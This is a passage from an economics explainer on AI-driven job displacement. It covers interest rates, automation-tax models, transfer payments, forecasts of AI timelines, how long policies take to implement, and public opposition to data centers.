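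Higher rates also lower the price of AI companies' shares. When investors discount future profits at 9 percent a year instead of 8, a profit ten years away is worth about 9 percent less today. Companies that pay for research by selling shares would raise less money.

In a November 2026 speech, New York Fed president John Williams named AI investment as one of three causes of US inflation of about 3.5 percent, along with tariffs and wars that have raised energy prices. The former Fed economist Claudia Sahm quotes much of the speech in *Work to Do* (2026), and takes his remark that there was "still work to do" on inflation as a hint that rates would rise in December. Williams also described a "two-track economy", in which AI investment is booming while housing and other investment are weak.

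Williams expects inflation to slow to just above 2 percent in 2027, partly because the supply of AI-related goods will catch up with demand. His forecast does not depend on AI companies spending less. He found little evidence that the AI boom was causing broader or more persistent inflation, and Sahm interprets the rate increases as insurance in case it does.

Other officials seem more worried. Several saw price pressure spreading beyond industries directly affected by data centers, according to minutes of the Fed's October meeting quoted in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, told clients that AI-related demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach". To offset it, the Fed would have to bring the parts of the economy that do respond to interest rates close to recession, including people with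 mortgages and car loans, and small firms that borrow to pay their staff.

Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, warns that higher borrowing costs could force AI companies to cut their spending. Such cuts would have a large effect on the rest of the economy. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimates that AI investment accounted for roughly 65 percent of US growth over three quarters, though excluding imported equipment would lower the figure somewhat. But Donovan's view fits the economics of chips better. If Congress began large payments to households now, the resulting rise in interest rates would probably reduce home building well before it reduced spending on chips.

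A slump would reduce investment, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the loss of jobs to automation. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of those losses happen in the first year of a recession, when firms look hardest for savings. Payments that prevented a slump could therefore encourage companies to build more computing capacity while giving them less reason to lay off staff suddenly.

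### Should governments tax automation?

The US tax system favors machines over people because it taxes income from new equipment much more lightly than wages. Ending that advantage would make the system neutral. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo go further and support an extra tax on automation, because the last tasks that firms automate add little to productivity but still eliminate jobs. They also find that cutting taxes on labor can raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and 2018.

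The usual argument against taxing machines comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and redistribute income by taxing people. But their result requires the government to tax different kinds of workers separately, and a tax office can see that someone earns little but not whether she lost her job to AI or chose to work less.

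**Helping people who can't change occupation.** *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) divides workers into routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. Generous benefits for low earners would lead some non-routine workers to work less so that they qualify. A consultant who charges $200 an hour could earn a clerk's $40,000 in four hours a week and collect the same benefits as the clerk. A tax on robots raises clerks' wages relative to consultants', so consultants gain less by cutting their hours and the government can offer more generous benefits.

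In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. The tax helps those who chose routine work before robots became cheap. Once those workers have retired, the tax would only encourage young people to train for jobs that machines can do, so the best tax falls to zero. A government might still struggle to keep a promise to end it, because in every decade there would be routine workers whom a new tax could help.

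Bill Gates has argued for a robot tax to replace the revenue lost when robots take over jobs. Rebelo and colleagues reject this reason because automation raises total tax revenue in their model. In an earlier version of their paper, they also find that robots should be taxed only while automation is partial. If AI took over all routine work, there would be no routine workers left whose wages the tax could raise.

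**Giving people time to move.** Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, let displaced workers change jobs, but slowly. To match US evidence on routine jobs after 1985, they assume that only 2.7 percent of affected workers move to other work each year. After five years, 87 percent would still be in the affected jobs. In simplified form, their formula for the best tax is

tax rate = (affected workers' wages ÷ spending on the technology) × extra value of a dollar to those workers × wage loss

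Suppose affected workers earn $500 billion in total, firms spend $250 billion on AI, and an extra dollar is worth 25 percent more to these workers than to the average person. If their pay falls by 0.2 percent when firms use 1 percent more AI, the wage loss is 0.2. The workers earn twice what firms spend on AI, so the best tax is 2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 10 percent. Once half of the workers have moved to other work and firms spend $1 trillion on AI, the tax should be only about 1 percent, because it would distort much more spending to help fewer people.

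This may help explain a result in Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*. They find that concern about inequality justifies taxing robots, but that the best tax may shrink as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) recommend slowing automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. A displaced worker may expect to earn well again in five years, but banks won't lend to her on that basis, so she has to cut her spending now. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too quickly because they ignore this when they weigh the cost of automating today against later profits.

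| | Recommended policy | How long it lasts | If the government can compensate displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebelo and colleagues | Tax of 5.1% in the first decade, 2.2% in the second and 0.6% in the third | About 30 years | No tax if payments can depend on occupation |
| Costinot and Werning | Small tax | May shrink as automation spreads | No tax if payments can reach exactly those who lose |
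| Lehr and Restrepo | Tax of 7.5% to 10% from 1985 to 1995 | Down to 1% by 2020 | No tax with targeted payments, but still some tax with a broader safety net |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Considerably slower automation, which raises welfare by 4% | About 40 years | Slowing automation still helps, even with generous social insurance |

Accurate compensation would remove most of the case for these taxes, but governments have rarely managed it. According to a study that Lehr and Restrepo cite, the federal program meant to help American workers hurt by foreign trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of pay they lost to it. Certifying why someone lost a job is hard, and it would probably be harder with AI, because a firm that uses AI can hire fewer people without dismissing anyone.

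### Can transfers replace an automation tax?

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example with seven firms, a firm that automates a task bears only $5 of the $35 in sales that the industry loses. They therefore favor a tax that makes the firm bear the rest, which here would be $30 per task. With the tax, firms would automate 35 percent of their work instead of 65 percent.

A universal payment doesn't change how much firms automate in this model. Everyone receives the same amount whether or not they have a job, so losing a job still reduces a worker's spending by as much as before. The payment may even increase automation in the long run, because higher sales attract new firms, and each firm in a more crowded industry bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A tax on profits doesn't reduce automation either, since it takes the same fraction of a firm's profit however much the firm automates.

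Payments that replace displaced workers' pay do reduce the problem. The table extends the example.

| Lost pay that displaced workers recover | Share of work firms automate without a tax | Share that maximizes their combined profit | Tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 35% | $30 |
| 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | $15 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | None |

If displaced workers recovered all of their lost pay, no tax would be needed, and the best amount of automation would be higher than what firms choose in the first row. The model supports compensating workers and automating more as much as it supports slowing AI down, though it is often read as an argument for slowing down. In practice, the choice depends on whether a government can replace nearly all of the lost pay without discouraging people from looking for work. If it can't, a smaller tax could cover the remaining gap.

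The model leaves out the possibility that the central bank could restore demand by cutting interest rates, which would weaken the argument for the tax. The argument is stronger when rates are already near zero.

### How much would a tax slow AI?

Taxes of 5 to 10 percent would hardly delay the adoption of AI, because it is getting cheaper so quickly. If the cost of using AI for a task halves every year, a 10 percent tax postpones when AI becomes cheaper than a worker by about seven weeks. If the cost falls 200-fold in a year, as token prices reportedly have, the delay is about a week. The tax would have to double the price to delay adoption by a full year when costs are halving annually.

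The studies in the first table are based on industrial robots and office computers, which spread over decades, so they don't show that a 10 percent tax is right for AI. If AI displaces people faster, more of them will be stuck in declining jobs at any one time, which is a reason for a higher tax at first. But the formula also implies a lower tax as spending on AI grows. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI that accounts for both effects.

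A government would also have to decide what to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, lists five existing proposals for a robot tax, including a higher corporate tax, a levy on firms that automate and lay people off, and an end to tax deductions for automation equipment. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a higher corporate tax wouldn't change how much firms automate. Firms could avoid a layoff levy by not replacing people who leave, and a new company that had never employed anyone would pay nothing. A token tax is easier to audit, as *Position* points out, but it also falls on AI that helps people do their jobs.

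Taxing the use of AI costs society less than slowing AI's progress. Suppose a firm pays $100 for AI that replaces $130 of labor. With a 1 percent tax, the firm still uses the AI, and the government has a dollar to give to displaced workers. The tax deters only firms that would have saved less than a dollar by switching to AI, so the economy loses little. If slower research makes the AI cost $101 instead, the extra dollar pays for the additional resources needed to do the same work, leaving nothing to give to displaced workers.

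Lehr and Restrepo find that faster technical progress always raises welfare when the best tax is in place. In their study of routine jobs, slower progress would have brought no overall gain even without a tax. These findings are a good argument against slowing research to protect jobs. They don't address other reasons for slowing research, such as the risk that people misuse AI or lose control of it, because the model doesn't include those risks.

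Lehr and Restrepo assume that technology improves at the same rate whether or not the government taxes it. But AI companies pay for research partly with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, so a tax large enough to reduce sales substantially would also slow research.

### Can policy keep up?

Forecasts of when AI could do most office work differ by about 20 years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. According to the update, AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. The update gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

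In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) said 2047. They answered in April and May, before several of this year's largest advances, so some might give earlier dates now.

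Neither group was forecasting when people will lose their jobs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. The history of electric motors supports their view. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories didn't get half of their power from electric motors until around 1920, because owners had to redesign their buildings and workflows. AI may spread faster because it is software and can do some of the redesigning itself. New companies can also build their operations around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

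Governments can act within weeks if they already have the tools, but new institutions take years:

| Policy | Decision | First effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic checks | March 2020 | April 2020 | About 2 weeks |
| Global minimum tax on large companies | October 2021 | January 2024 | Over 2 years |
| US federal income tax | Congress proposed an amendment in 1909 | 1913 | 4 years |
| Social Security pensions | August 1935 | January 1940 | Over 4 years |
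| Alaska's dividend | Voters approved the fund in 1976 | 1982 | 6 years |

These delays don't include the years of argument that came before each decision. The checks went out quickly because the tax authority already had most people's addresses or bank details. Unemployment benefits were harder to adjust. Congress added a flat $600 a week in 2020 because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. AI Frontiers says that poor payment and benefit systems hampered pandemic relief around the world, and recommends improving them now. Changes in ownership take longest. AI Frontiers cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want to start experimenting now with giving everyone capital because broad ownership would take decades to achieve.

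If the AI Futures Project is right and firms adopt the new systems quickly, the United States would have to rely on checks, existing unemployment insurance and changes to existing tax rates, because a wealth fund or individual accounts would still be too small to help. If the later forecasts are right, or organizations change slowly, there is time to build both the fund and the accounts. Building a payment system two years late would do more harm than building it ten years early, because a late system leaves people without income and an early one only costs a little to maintain.

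Displacement is also harder to manage when it happens quickly. Suppose AI displaces 10 million Americans, each of whom needs a year to find other work and receives $30,000 in the meantime. Spread over 20 years, this would leave half a million people out of work at a time, and support would cost $15 billion a year. Over two years, five million would be out of work at a time, and support would cost $150 billion a year. The total cost is the same, but in the two-year case so many people would be looking for jobs at once that most would need longer than a year to find one.

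### Would income support reduce opposition to AI?

Voters may be able to slow AI more than the Fed can, because a company can absorb a higher interest rate but can't build a data center without a permit. Measures restricting data centers passed in 44 places in the November 2026 elections, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites. In a Pew survey that summer, 60 percent of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area.

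These votes don't show that people would accept AI if they had a secure income. Many residents oppose data centers because of electricity bills, water use or noise, and a monthly check wouldn't remove those problems. A data center also creates few permanent local jobs, while the jobs that AI displaces may be in another state.

Evidence from trade suggests that compensating workers who lose their jobs can reduce political opposition. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that American voters turned against the government where foreign competition had eliminated jobs, but less so where more of the affected workers had been approved for special assistance. Compensation might do less to reduce opposition to AI if people value their work for more than the pay.

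Workers have also accepted machines in exchange for money. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast gave up rules that limited labor-saving equipment. Employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers because of the new methods and paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Shipping companies could then switch to containers with much less resistance.

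The argument for developing AI quickly and compensating displaced workers is that delay would be expensive if AI makes the economy much more productive. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation eventually raises output by 10 percent at full employment. That would be $3.3 trillion a year in today's US economy, so postponing the full gain by one year would cost roughly that much. Paying $30,000 to each of 10 million displaced workers would cost $300 billion, less than a tenth as much. Delay would also postpone any medical and scientific advances that AI makes possible, which would benefit people without jobs too.

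This comparison shows only that the winners could afford to compensate the losers. The trade program's record of one cent on the dollar suggests that they often don't.

**The case for waiting until support exists.** The dockworkers received a good settlement because they could stop the machines. Most office workers have no comparable power, and people whose labor is no longer needed would have even less. If Congress promises support that begins only after workers are displaced, it can break the promise once voters lose interest, and the owners of AI may by then have more influence over Congress. Opposition to AI gives its developers and their allies in government a reason to accept support programs now. Slower adoption would also give the government time to find out who is losing income and which programs work.

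But pacing adoption has drawbacks and is difficult to enforce. Customers can buy from foreign competitors that use AI freely, and a country can't easily tell whether a firm is using AI to replace people or to help them. Politicians could keep extending the delay to protect particular occupations, even after support was in place. People who would benefit from cheaper services, including many with low incomes, would have to wait.

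The two positions are closer if Congress enacts the support before displacement becomes widespread, with payments that start automatically when employment falls. AI companies wouldn't have to wait for the payments to begin, and workers wouldn't have to rely on a promise to legislate later. The law would be more credible if it also specified the taxes that would fund the payments.

Income support could make it easier to ignore other objections to AI. A person with a guaranteed income may still worry about surveillance, a few companies becoming too powerful, or AI systems that their developers can't control. If most voters join the debate because they fear unemployment, removing that fear could weaken the coalition that wants stricter safety rules. It could also improve the debate, because people who weren't worried about their rent could judge the other risks separately.

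The other objections also call for different limits. People concerned about jobs need to slow only the adoption of AI, because a system that never leaves the laboratory displaces no office workers. A pause in research wouldn't protect a paralegal whose firm can replace her with existing software. Someone who thinks the most capable systems could be dangerous even inside the company that develops them would want to slow research or require safety tests during development, since a tax on using AI in offices would do little to reduce that danger.
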